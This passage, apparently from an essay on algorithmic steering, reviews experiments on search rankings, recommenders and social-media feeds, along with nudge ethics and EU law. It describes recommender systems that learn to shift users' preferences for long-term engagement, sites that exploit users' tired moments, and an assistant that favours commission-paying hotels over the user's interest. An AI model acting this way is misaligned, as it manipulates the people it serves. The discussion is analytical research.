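In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power on real search engines. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded about 57,000 clicks by 85 people in their everyday searches, nearly all of them on Google.

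People clicked on Google's first result in 43 per cent of cases when it was in its usual place, but in only 24 per cent when it swapped places with the second, a loss of about 44 per cent of its clicks. It lost more than half when it swapped with the third. If the position model were exactly right, the drop to 24 per cent would mean that people look at second place 56 per cent as often as first, close to the 60 per cent in the hotel example. But part of the drop must come from substitution, because someone who wants one good answer may find it in the result that replaced the original at the top.

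In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone could find support for several different rankings. But Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the usual second or third result did when the extension moved it to the top, which means people were responding to what the results offered as well as to their position.

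In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's owner, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the European Union's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down the results and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. With this antitrust case in mind, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imitated the combination on searches where Google showed such a box. When the first result dropped one place and had advertisements and boxes around it, it got 66 per cent fewer clicks than when it was first and the advertisements and boxes were hidden. Those searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the total.

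The 85 participants were acquaintances and other trusted contacts of the researchers, so they may not be typical, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places. Feedback from an early test round gave no sign that users noticed the changes, which supports the part of premise 4 about how steering feels. However, an experiment on Bing for the Commission's case ended after a week because the rearranged results had become noticeably worse. A search engine can probably swap two good results without users noticing, but they would be likely to notice a bad one at the top.

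A more recent experiment, *Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms* (Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues, 2024; final version October 2026), tested a ranking of people. Its 332 participants worked in 83 teams on a creative task. Software assigned some participants to teams, while others picked teammates from a list of recommendations. For some of those who picked, the software ranked people with different backgrounds and expertise higher. These participants chose teammates less like themselves, and their teams did better than those of participants who chose from an unaltered list.

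Participants were mostly unaware of this influence, although the researchers had deliberately not told them which version they were using. The steering served an organisation's aim of diverse teams and took advantage of people's tendency to choose others like themselves when they choose freely. Participants who wanted above all to be on a good team got more of what they wanted, but those who wanted teammates they would find easy to talk to may have got less, and they couldn't tell because the list didn't explain its order.

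### Clicks that would have happened anyway

All these experiments keep the list and change its order. A company can also cite how many people click on its recommendations, but this is little evidence of steering, because many of those people were already looking for the item. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to separate those people's clicks from the ones that Amazon's recommendations caused.

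The method relies on sudden jumps in a product's popularity. Suppose 1,000 people a day visit the page for a hiking boot, and 100 of them click on the socks that Amazon recommends beside it. Then a newspaper praises the boot and 4,000 extra people visit, while no more people than usual look for the socks directly. Of the extra visitors, 100 click on the socks, which is 2.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the usual visitors, many of whom were presumably buying gear for a walk. If the recommendation influences both groups equally, it causes at most about 25 of the usual 100 clicks, and at least about 75 of those people would have found the socks anyway.

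These figures are invented, but the proportion is realistic. Sharma and his colleagues studied more than 4,000 products whose traffic had jumped and estimated that at least 75 per cent of the clicks on recommendations would have happened without them. In those cases, the recommender was mainly a short cut to something people already wanted.

The estimate assumes that the extra visitors respond to recommendations much as ordinary visitors do, and curious newspaper readers may not. Shopping without recommendations can still involve ranking, since many people who would have found the socks anyway would have searched for them on Amazon, which orders its search results too. So the estimate suggests that recommendations had limited influence, but it doesn't measure the influence of the site as a whole. A quarter of clicks on recommendations is also a very large number on a site the size of Amazon,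 although some of those clicks would have led people to things they were glad to discover.

YouTube raises the same problem, because if someone watches a lot of extreme political videos, the recommender may have led her to them or only responded to an interest she already had. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then watched what the real user had watched next, while others with the same history followed simple rules to choose among YouTube's recommendations.

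On average, the bots that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users did, and the difference was greatest for people who watched a lot of it. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos, while the home page adjusted more slowly. The heavy viewers must therefore have chosen partisan videos more often than the recommender alone would have led them to.

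This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender was pushing unwilling viewers towards extremes, at least after the company changed it in 2019. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because a bot can't become curious, annoyed or convinced. The real users' histories may also have included earlier recommendations that helped form their tastes. The study compares two ways of using YouTube from a certain day onwards, so it can't show how viewers' tastes and opinions developed before then.

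### What feeds do to opinions

In an experiment published in 2023, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one during the 2020 American election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change substantially altered the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

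The Meta experiment could have missed an effect of feed algorithms on political opinions, because it only switched the algorithm off for people who had already been using it. If the algorithm changes someone's views or habits early on and the changes last, switching it off later will appear to do nothing.

Gauthier and colleagues tested switching in both directions between the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov. About 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid participants to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. Among participants whose feed the researchers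 could check directly, 89 per cent were using the assigned one.

Switching the algorithm on had several effects on people who had been using the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Moved to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
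| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

They also gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The party they supported and how much they disliked the other side did not detectably change.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions, much as in the Meta experiment. A small sample can't explain this, because this half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other.

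The researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. The difference was smaller for liberal posts, which made up 33.0 and 32.0 per cent. Posts by political activists were more common in the algorithmic feed, while posts by news organisations made up 11.3 per cent of it, compared with 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

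Gauthier and colleagues think the effects lasted because of the accounts people followed. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see much of what it had introduced her to. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably found many of their accounts through it, so turning it off for seven weeks changed little.

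The asymmetry could also have arisen because the users who began on the chronological feed had rejected the default, so they may have differed from other users in ways that made them respond differently. It remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control. If such differences explain the asymmetry, the default feed influenced people who had chosen to avoid it.

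The results also concern one platform at one time, under an owner with strong political views, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone. The sample was too small to show reliably who changed their minds, though the effects seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment, in which researchers moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down within X's algorithmic feed and this changed how people felt about the other party. So a feed that has no measurable effect on partisan hostility as the company runs it may still have one if somebody reorders the posts for that purpose.

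### Seeing, clicking and believing

A ranking can affect what people see, what they click and what they think, and the size of one effect is a poor guide to the size of the others. X's algorithm showed people far fewer posts from news organisations, but they kept following news organisations as before. The increase in conservative posts was much smaller than the drop in news posts, yet both the accounts people followed and their opinions shifted in a conservative direction.

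The three also differ in how much the person contributes. A user has almost no part in deciding which post appears first in an algorithmic feed, except through her past behaviour. Whether she follows an account depends much more on her own response, and 88 per cent of the people who moved to X's algorithmic feed still followed no conservative account at the end. Her opinions depend on even more, including her friends, the news and what she already believed.

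Premise 2, that the outcome depends on the system's settings, is therefore nearly always true of what appears on the screen. It is true of a substantial minority of clicks when the options are close substitutes, as good hotels and good search results often are. For opinions, the X experiment suggests that it was true of roughly one person in twenty on any given question after seven weeks.

That last group is small, but its members may have the most trouble discovering what happened. A traveller who suspects that she booked the Miramar only because it was near the top can scroll down and look at the Estrela. A user who has come to think less of Zelensky can probably give reasons, some of them from posts by people she chose to follow. She can judge whether those reasons are good, but she can't easily find out which others a different feed would have shown her.

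## How algorithmic steering differs from a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein set standards for acceptable nudges. In a column that The Living Library reposted, Thaler asks for nudges to be transparent, easy to opt out of (preferably with one click) and likely to improve the lives of the people they influence. In their book, he and Sunstein leave it to those people to judge whether their lives have improved. They also take from the philosopher John Rawls the principle that a government should adopt only policies it could defend to its citizens in public.

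The table applies these conditions to three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Easy to avoid? | Serves people by their own judgement? | Defensible in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer enrols staff in a pension unless they decline | Yes, if declining takes one short form | Most of them, probably | Yes |
| A feed ranks posts by predicted engagement | Any one post is, but the selection isn't | Partly | In general terms |
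| A hotel site pre-ticks cancellation cover for €14 | Yes, for customers who notice it | Only those who wanted cover | Hardly |

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, object that the freedom to opt out matters less than it seems, because policymakers use nudges in situations where people tend not to opt out. The objection is stronger against the ticked box than against the pension, because the site profits from customers who overlook the box. A feed raises a different problem, because a user can easily scroll past any post but can't scroll to the posts the software left out. If she wants a different order, she has to find a setting, and on Instagram that setting didn't last.

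The condition about people's own judgement is simplest to apply when they already know what they want. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) imagines a professor, Edna, who has long meant to join her university's pension plan but never got around to it. Automatic enrolment gives her what she wanted. He also includes people with self-control problems, such as a smoker who wants to quit and does so because of the pictures on the packet. In his informal online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had a self-control problem. A feed could help such people too, but ranking by engagement may strengthen the impulses they want to resist.

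In a harder example, Mary's health insurer enrols her in its cheap Bronze plan, and she prefers Bronze. If it had enrolled her in the expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred Gold. She approves of whichever plan she gets, so the insurer can't use her judgement to choose the default. Sunstein admits this, but points out that the insurer could still use it to rule out any plan she disliked. To choose between the others, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. Johnson and Goldstein's experiment on organ donation included a group that had to choose, and the consent rate under the opt-out default was close to that group's. But nobody could choose actively among thousands of posts. The nearest equivalent for a feed is to ask users about a sample, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter.

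We can test whether a designer could defend an arrangement in public by writing an honest notice explaining it. The employer could tell staff, "We enrol you because most of you want a pension and few of you get around to filling in the form." The notice beside the hotel's box might read, "We ticked this because we earn €6 on every policy and many customers don't notice." A company is very unlikely to print that. A social media company could truthfully say that it shows people posts they are likely to respond to, but this leaves out why it wants them to respond.

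Hansen and Jespersen think even a good public defence is not enough. A minister can defend a default in parliament while the person filling in the form never notices it. They therefore distinguish nudges that are transparent to the people they influence from those that are not.

### From the speed hump to the map

*Hypernudge* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. A driver can ignore Google Maps' directions, but if she misses a turning, the software works out a new route from her new position and the latest traffic. Yeung calls Google Maps a hypernudge because it continuously adjusts to each driver.

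The ticked box is nearer to the speed hump, but the hotel site could turn it into a hypernudge in four steps:

1. **Observe.** The site records that the traveller unticks boxes when she books on her laptop in the morning but leaves them ticked when she books on her phone late at night.
2. **Predict.** From her record and those of similar customers, the software estimates that she would keep a ticked box 20 per cent of the time in the morning and 80 per cent of the time at 11 p.m.
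3. **Adjust.** She once abandoned a morning booking after finding a ticked box, so the site now shows her an empty box in the morning and a ticked one at night.
4. **Observe again.** She books at midnight and keeps the cover. The software raises its estimate for late bookings and starts ticking the box from 10 p.m.

Yeung describes information flowing in three directions in algorithmic steering. A traveller's behaviour changes the page she sees, the company can store her data for other uses, and trends among all customers also change her page.

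She can still clear the box with one tap at any hour, so the cover technically remains as easy to avoid as before. But the site now offers her that opt-out only when she is unlikely to use it. An easy opt-out protects people from a fixed default because the designer can't know who will be tired when they reach the page. A designer who can tell when someone is tired can remove most of that protection while keeping the opt-out.

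Individual targeting also makes steering harder for outsiders to check. A journalist who sees a ticked box on an ordinary site can photograph it and warn everyone, but two customers of a site that targets individuals may see different boxes. Constant revision makes checking harder still, because an inspector who approved a page in March may know little about the page in April. Yeung cites a 2015 account that Facebook typically changed its feed algorithm two or three times a week. One such change can affect millions of people, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

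Neither feature is objectionable in itself, as Yeung's own example of Google Maps shows. It targets the individual and revises its advice constantly, and most drivers are glad that it does. Sunstein treats satellite navigation as a model of a respectful nudge because the driver chooses the destination and the device helps her reach it, so its paternalism concerns only the means. The important difference between the map and the hotel's box is who sets the objective. If the traveller could tell the site to remind her about cover only when she's booking for her father, the same software would carry out her wishes. As it is, the nightly tick serves the site's revenue, and it gets better at doing so each time she books.

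Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but she bases this on how they work, not on measurements of their effects. In the experiments on defaults and rankings, effects ranged from very large to undetectable, and better data don't guarantee a larger effect. For example, if a traveller dislikes insurance enough to check every box carefully even at midnight, better data will only show that the site's nudges don't work on them.

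Yeung doubts that the traveller would be giving meaningful consent if she agreed to all of this when opening her account. Yeung cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies of the services one uses would take 244 hours a year, and companies often find new uses for data after people have agreed. Even a customer who read everything would be agreeing to a method whose later results nobody could yet describe. The traveller decides much more when she tells an assistant to find somewhere quiet for under €120.

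### When the system changes what people want

In all these cases the page changes while the traveller's wishes stay the same. A system can go further and change the wishes, as ordinary nudges sometimes do. Sunstein describes a man called Jonathan who enjoyed talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings stopped him. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it, and he is glad of the warnings even though they didn't help him do what he had wanted to do.

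Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why a recommender might change preferences in ways that suit the system. In simplified notation, let *u*ₜ be a user's preferences in week *t* and *s*ₜ what the system shows her. Her preferences the following week depend on both:

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*u*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

A system that maximises engagement over many weeks can do so by showing a user what she already likes, or by shifting her preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

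Suppose a viewer watches 50 per cent of the documentaries a platform offers her and 40 per cent of the celebrity gossip. Her taste for documentaries is stable, but every week of gossip makes her 5 percentage points more likely to watch it, up to a maximum of 80 per cent. Each week the platform offers her 100 videos, either all documentaries or all gossip.

| Period | Documentaries watched | Gossip videos watched |
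|---|---|---|
| First week | 50 | 40 |
| First 4 weeks | 200 | 190 |
| First 20 weeks | 1,000 | 1,420 |

A system that maximises viewing over a week or a month will show her documentaries. One that maximises it over twenty weeks will show her gossip, although she likes it less at the start. No engineer has to decide to change her taste, because the gain is already there in the numbers for the software to find. (A system with a short horizon might change her taste as well, but only by accident, since it gains nothing from the change.)

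By the end she watches four gossip videos in every five and may sincerely say that she enjoys them. The platform then serves her well by her own judgment, though it would have failed by the judgment she held in the first week. Sunstein sees the danger in relying on approval that a nudge has produced, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. Counterfactual control doesn't settle the matter either, because in week 20 she gets the gossip she wants and could search for documentaries if she wanted them.

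Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate such shifts before they release a system. They train a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender, then penalise recommenders that shift preferences outside a "safe" range. One way to define that range is by how preferences would have changed without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still engaged users.

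The researchers could look up the simulated users' preferences, but real users' preferences have to be inferred, imperfectly, from clicks. "No interference" is also hard to define for a platform, because users can only watch what some system has put on the screen. A random selection or a chronological feed would change their tastes too. Choosing one as the baseline requires a judgment about which influences count as normal, and that judgment can't be made from data alone.

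Evidence from real users is more limited. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, asked Chinese undergraduates to replace their personalised feeds for 14 days with feeds that were chronological or based on their social contacts. The students reported seeing a wider range of content, and the range moved back towards its old level when they returned to personalised feeds. This is weak evidence of changed preferences because it relies on what educated young volunteers reported, and the replacement feeds differed from the old ones in other ways, such as making friends' posts more prominent. The quick return also suggests that the feeds mainly changed what the students saw, since a lasting change in taste should have kept the range wider.

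In a second experiment, Zhu and Wang found that a label marking a product as recommended swayed quick purchases more than considered opinions. Students who were more aware of algorithmic influence were not detectably better at resisting it. So telling people that a feed is steering them may help less than defenders of transparency hope, although a short laboratory task can't show effects over months.

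The experiment that moved X users to an algorithmic feed is much stronger evidence, because it was large and randomised and some political opinions changed within seven weeks. The Bing experiment also shows that a changed default can lead people to prefer something they had avoided. But neither experiment shows that software changed people's preferences because doing so served its objective. X's algorithm may have changed opinions as a side effect of ranking posts for some other purpose. To find out, researchers would need to compare how real users are affected by systems that optimise for short-term and long-term results, which is hard without a platform's help and raises ethical problems.

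### Hidden influence and missing manipulators

Many critics would say that the gossip platform manipulates its viewer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom Graff quotes, define manipulation as imposing an intentionally hidden influence on someone's decision-making. The nightly tick seems to qualify, at least if someone at the company knows how it works, because the traveller can see the box but not that the site ticks it only when she is tired.

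Graff tests the requirement of intention on an invented platform called Sharely. Alice opens the app one evening, sees many photographs of friends at parties, and begins to feel her own life is dull. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two and invites her friend Brandon. The software placed the advertisement after the photographs because it had detected that users like Alice click on such advertisements in the evening after seeing such posts.

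In another version, there is no advertisement, and Brandon happens to message Alice while she is in the same mood and asks her to the concert. She decides just as badly, but nobody would accuse Brandon of manipulating her, since he knew nothing about her state of mind. That is a good reason to think manipulation requires intention, but Graff then asks who at Sharely had the intention.

He considers three answers. The company might have had the intention, but philosophers mostly explain a group's intentions by those of its members, and a company's careful public statements are poor evidence of what it intends. An employee might have had it, but each one could truthfully deny having foreseen what the whole system would do to someone like Alice. The software itself might have had it, but that claim is too controversial for regulators to rely on.

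Jessica Pepp and colleagues, whose proposal Graff discusses, focus instead on why the influence occurs. They think it can be manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to affect people in this way. Brandon's message doesn't meet this condition, since he would have sent it whatever Alice's mood, but Sharely's feed does, since Sharely arranges it partly to get clicks from people like her. The same test separates Jonathan's friends, who might change his habits just by talking to him, from a system that shows a viewer gossip because gossip makes her watch more.

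Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction but worries that nobody can explain the particular outputs of a complex neural network. This may be less of a problem than he suggests, because we can know that engineers trained the software to favour whatever gets clicks without knowing why Alice saw one photograph before another.

He argues instead that online influence is wrong, whether or not it counts as manipulation, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. Other considerations can outweigh this wrong. He compares it to negligence. If a badly maintained building collapses on its tenants, the housing company is at fault whatever it intended. Someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can show which of them will fall ill.

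In Graff's account, autonomy requires that people can act for good reasons and that those reasons fit their wider commitments. The second requirement explains his title, *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. Suppose Alice had resolved to spend her free evenings learning French. She has a reason to go to the concert, since she might enjoy it, but that reason matters to her mainly because of a passing insecurity. Missing one evening of French is trivial, but if Sharely reaches her at weak moments night after night, she may never learn the language and may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who wanted to. The app could do this by causing the insecurity or just by detecting it.

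There is some evidence that platforms can detect such moods. According to a leaked Facebook document reported by *The Australian* in 2017, the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements.

Graff offers his examples as illustrations and doesn't claim to have shown how often the harm occurs. He also admits that research on social media and self-esteem is inconclusive. Shop windows and friends play on people's moods too, so his view holds only if the feed leaves people less autonomous than they would otherwise be. He argues that it does, because the software is unusually precise about people's moods and exploits them without restraint. This is plausible, but some people would have given up French even without an app, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the risk.

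Manipulation and loss of authorship can also occur separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* distinguishes being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. A customer who has learned to untick every box still decides for herself, but a site that keeps trying to trick her fails to respect her. Alice's case may be the reverse, since she loses some control over her evenings although nobody intended this.

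Both accounts therefore seem worth keeping. Manipulation suits the pre-ticked box, because somebody probably chose it and the company can see the results in its sales figures, while Graff's idea of negligence suits the feed. A company can also move from negligence to manipulation. If its own tests show that an arrangement works mainly on people who are tired or insecure, and it keeps the arrangement for that reason, it can no longer claim that nobody intended the effect.

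### Somebody has to choose the order

Sunstein's main reply to such criticism is that people can't escape choice architecture. In *The Ethics of Nudging*, Sunstein (2015) observes that even the weather nudges people and concludes that objecting to nudging as such is pointless. A feed also needs some choice architecture. According to the account Yeung cites, the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at 300. Some rule had to determine which ones she would see, even if the rule was only to show the newest.

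Some rules are much better for the user than others, which strengthens the defence. Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, cite the philosopher John Danaher, among others, for the view that recommenders can be a beneficial and even necessary way to find relevant content in the time people have. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that filtering can help people respond to reasons, and that a recommendation doesn't threaten autonomy merely because it leads a person to something she would not otherwise have chosen. It may introduce her to a reason she hadn't considered, or direct her to experts she is right to trust, since nobody can check everything alone.

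These are real benefits, and anyone who proposes to do without recommenders has to say what would replace them. But the argument from inevitability shows only that there must be some order. The Lisbon list needs a first hotel, but it needn't be the one that pays 18 per cent commission. The argument is weaker still for the cancellation cover, because the site could leave the box empty or ask every customer to answer yes or no. Its designer instead chose the setting that sells the most cover.

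Hansen and Jespersen make a similar reply on behalf of citizens. They agree that context always influences people's choices, but they argue that someone who deliberately arranges it to change behaviour takes on responsibilities that don't arise when the influence is accidental. A restaurant that happens to be nearest the station has an advantage nobody designed. But if the station's owner moves the exit so that passengers pass his brother's restaurant, passengers can ask him to justify the move, even though the exit had to be somewhere.

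Sunstein accepts that people can reasonably object to particular nudges, so the two sides disagree less than you would think from their slogans. Duration matters too, because an influence that would be harmless for the ten minutes a tourist spends with a brochure might not be if it lasted three hours every day. Cosmos Institute estimates that algorithms mediate about a fifth of people's waking lives. This is a rough figure, based on the assumption that recommenders steer two thirds of the five hours a day people spend on social media, video and music.

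A ranking that serves a company's interests doesn't necessarily harm users. Greminger's model of hotel rankings suggests that the order that earns a site the most can be almost as good for customers as the order designed for them. The problem arises when the company's interests and the users' conflict. Naudts and colleagues warn that talk of personalisation can conceal what they call self-serving optimisation, in which a platform picks the goal, usually engagement or revenue, and adjusts everything from design to hiring to pursue it. Users of such a platform can influence what the software predicts about them, but they can't change the goal those predictions serve.

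### What EU law forbids

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Under the Act's preamble, this includes designs that have such an effect without anyone intending it, which avoids Graff's problem of the missing manipulator. The Amsterdam court found that Meta's practice of switching users back to the profiled feed was a prohibited design of this kind.

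The article applies to platforms and exempts most small companies, so it would cover a large booking site but not a hotel's own web page. It also excludes practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection, including many of the tricks shops use on consumers. The Consumer Rights Directive generally lets customers reclaim payment for an extra added through a pre-ticked box. But it excludes financial services such as insurance, so lawyers might dispute the traveller's right to reclaim the €14.

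Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. An ordinary ticked box falls outside the prohibition because it involves no AI. The version that appears only at night would probably fall outside it too, because €14 is a small loss. Alice's concert would also fail the harm test. The prohibition is better suited to a single serious deception than to time lost gradually over a hundred evenings.

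Neither prohibition depends on whose aims an arrangement serves. A platform that openly ranks posts for its own profit, and doesn't otherwise impair its users' decisions, breaks neither. Naudts and colleagues think the law should go further. They propose a right to "constructive optimisation", which would give citizens a say in the goals that the largest platforms pursue, though they leave open how anyone would enforce it. They also report that the president of the European Commission has asked for a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and profiling that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities.

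## Approving what a system has proposed

A ranked list gives the traveller several hotels to choose from, but her assistant shows her one hotel in Porto and an "Approve" button. She can still refuse, ask for another hotel or book one herself, and how much she decides depends on how she uses these options. Economists had a theory of this kind of decision long before AI assistants existed.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

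Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the company's divisions.

In the model, a subordinate proposes a project to a superior, who can always overrule him. The superior has a probability *E* of learning what the possible projects are worth, and *E* rises with the effort she puts into investigating. The subordinate has a probability *e* of learning the same. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he proposed. If only he is informed, she approves his proposal, because she would probably do worse by picking blindly. The subordinate therefore has real authority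 with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose the traveller uses her assistant for every booking on a long trip. The assistant always has a proposal, so *e* = 1. She examines one proposal in ten closely enough to know whether she would have chosen something else, and approves the rest at a glance, so *E* = 0.1. The assistant has real authority with probability (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, so it effectively decides 90 per cent of the bookings, although she approves all of them.

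How much the traveller loses by approving without looking depends on how closely the assistant's aims match hers. Aghion and Tirole measure the match with a number, *α*. If her favourite option is worth *B* to her, the favourite of the subordinate (here, the assistant) is worth *αB* to her on average. Say the best hotel is worth €100 to her and *α* is 0.95. Examining a proposal then gains her €5 on average, so if it takes €8 worth of her time, it is rational to approve without looking. If *α* is only 0.6, perhaps because the assistant favours hotels that pay commission, examining gains her €40 on average and is worth the time.

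This assumes that the traveller knows *α*. She can learn it by examining one proposal in ten, if she picks them at random. These spot checks give her little control over any one booking, but she can use them to decide whether to keep using the assistant.

Aghion and Tirole show that superiors also investigate less when they have too many subordinates or too little time. When decisions are urgent in their model, a superior approves without checking if the subordinate is reliable enough, and a shorter deadline makes this more likely. A site that warns the traveller that the price will rise in five minutes can therefore shift real authority to the assistant, even though she can still refuse.

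In their theory, not checking also has an advantage, because a subordinate works harder if he expects his proposals to be accepted. This hardly applies to a software assistant, since software doesn't get discouraged when someone rejects its suggestions.

An uninformed superior can sometimes refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has shown her information that rules out the worst options. The traveller might reject any proposal that doesn't state the hotel's distance from the centre and its cancellation terms. She still wouldn't know whether a better hotel existed, but she would no longer mistakenly approve one four kilometres from the centre.

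Aghion and Tirole warn that how often superiors overrule their subordinates needs correcting as a measure of real authority, because a subordinate may not propose a project that he knows will be rejected. Similarly, if the assistant has learned that the traveller turns down noisy hotels, it will stop proposing them. She may then approve everything it offers because the offers already reflect her wishes.

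### Recommendations that are costly to reject

Aghion and Tirole's superior defers because she doesn't know enough. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who can defer even when she knows enough to do better, because the recommendation acts as a default and rejecting it has a downside for her.

Their main example is a judge who must jail or release a defendant before trial. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost *c*₁, and releasing someone who goes on to offend or fails to appear has a cost *c*₂. A judge who weighs only these costs releases the defendant if she thinks the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than

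*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Suppose a judge thinks that releasing a defendant who then offends is three times as bad as jailing one who would not have offended. She should jail a defendant only if his risk of offending is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. Suppose also that software recommends jail. The judge weighs this with what she has seen in court and puts the risk at 20 per cent, so by her own standard she should release him. But if she does and he offends, she will have made the mistake against advice and may face an audit or a public outcry. McLaughlin and Spiess add a further penalty, Δ, to mistakes of this kind. If Δ is 4, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5 per cent, and she jails him.

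A judge faces the extra penalty only if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. This gives her a reason to agree with the software that has nothing to do with the defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the penalty from loss aversion, which helps to explain why people keep ordinary defaults.

Their simplest example shows how much this can matter. The judge and the software each see a separate random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to 1 or more. The software recommends jail if its number is above 0.5 and release otherwise. If jailing someone who would not offend is as bad as releasing someone who would, the model gives the following results.

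| How the judge decides | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Alone, without a recommendation | 25% |
| Using the recommendation purely as information | 12.5% |
| As above, but dreading a mistake made against "jail" | Up to 18.75% |
| Dreading a mistake made against either recommendation | Up to 25% |

In the extreme version of the last row, the judge always does what the software recommends. She has all the formal authority and as much information as the software, but she contributes nothing, and she is wrong as often as she would have been alone. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. They suggest designing the software to give the intimidating recommendation less often, or to give none when it is unsure.

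This is a theory, and the extra penalty will vary between workplaces. It is also debatable whether the judge is still the author of her decision. She acts on a reason when she jails the defendant, but that reason is to protect herself, and she would hardly endorse it as a ground for sending someone to jail. The traveller is under less pressure because nobody will audit her, though she may blame herself more for a bad hotel if she booked it after rejecting the assistant's choice.

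### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

An approver can always decline to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still do so when a wrong answer is readily available. The researchers asked a total of 3,132 participants six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that their chatbot almost always got wrong, and in one experiment they prepared the wrong answers in advance.

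In the first experiment, participants without the chatbot declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it. In a later experiment, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on the researchers' scale.

The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. When they repeated these terms before every question, participants consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and gave more correct answers. They declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent without the payments, but participants with the same payments and no chatbot declined 41 per cent of the time. In the final experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared without participants asking for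 it, and the results were similar.

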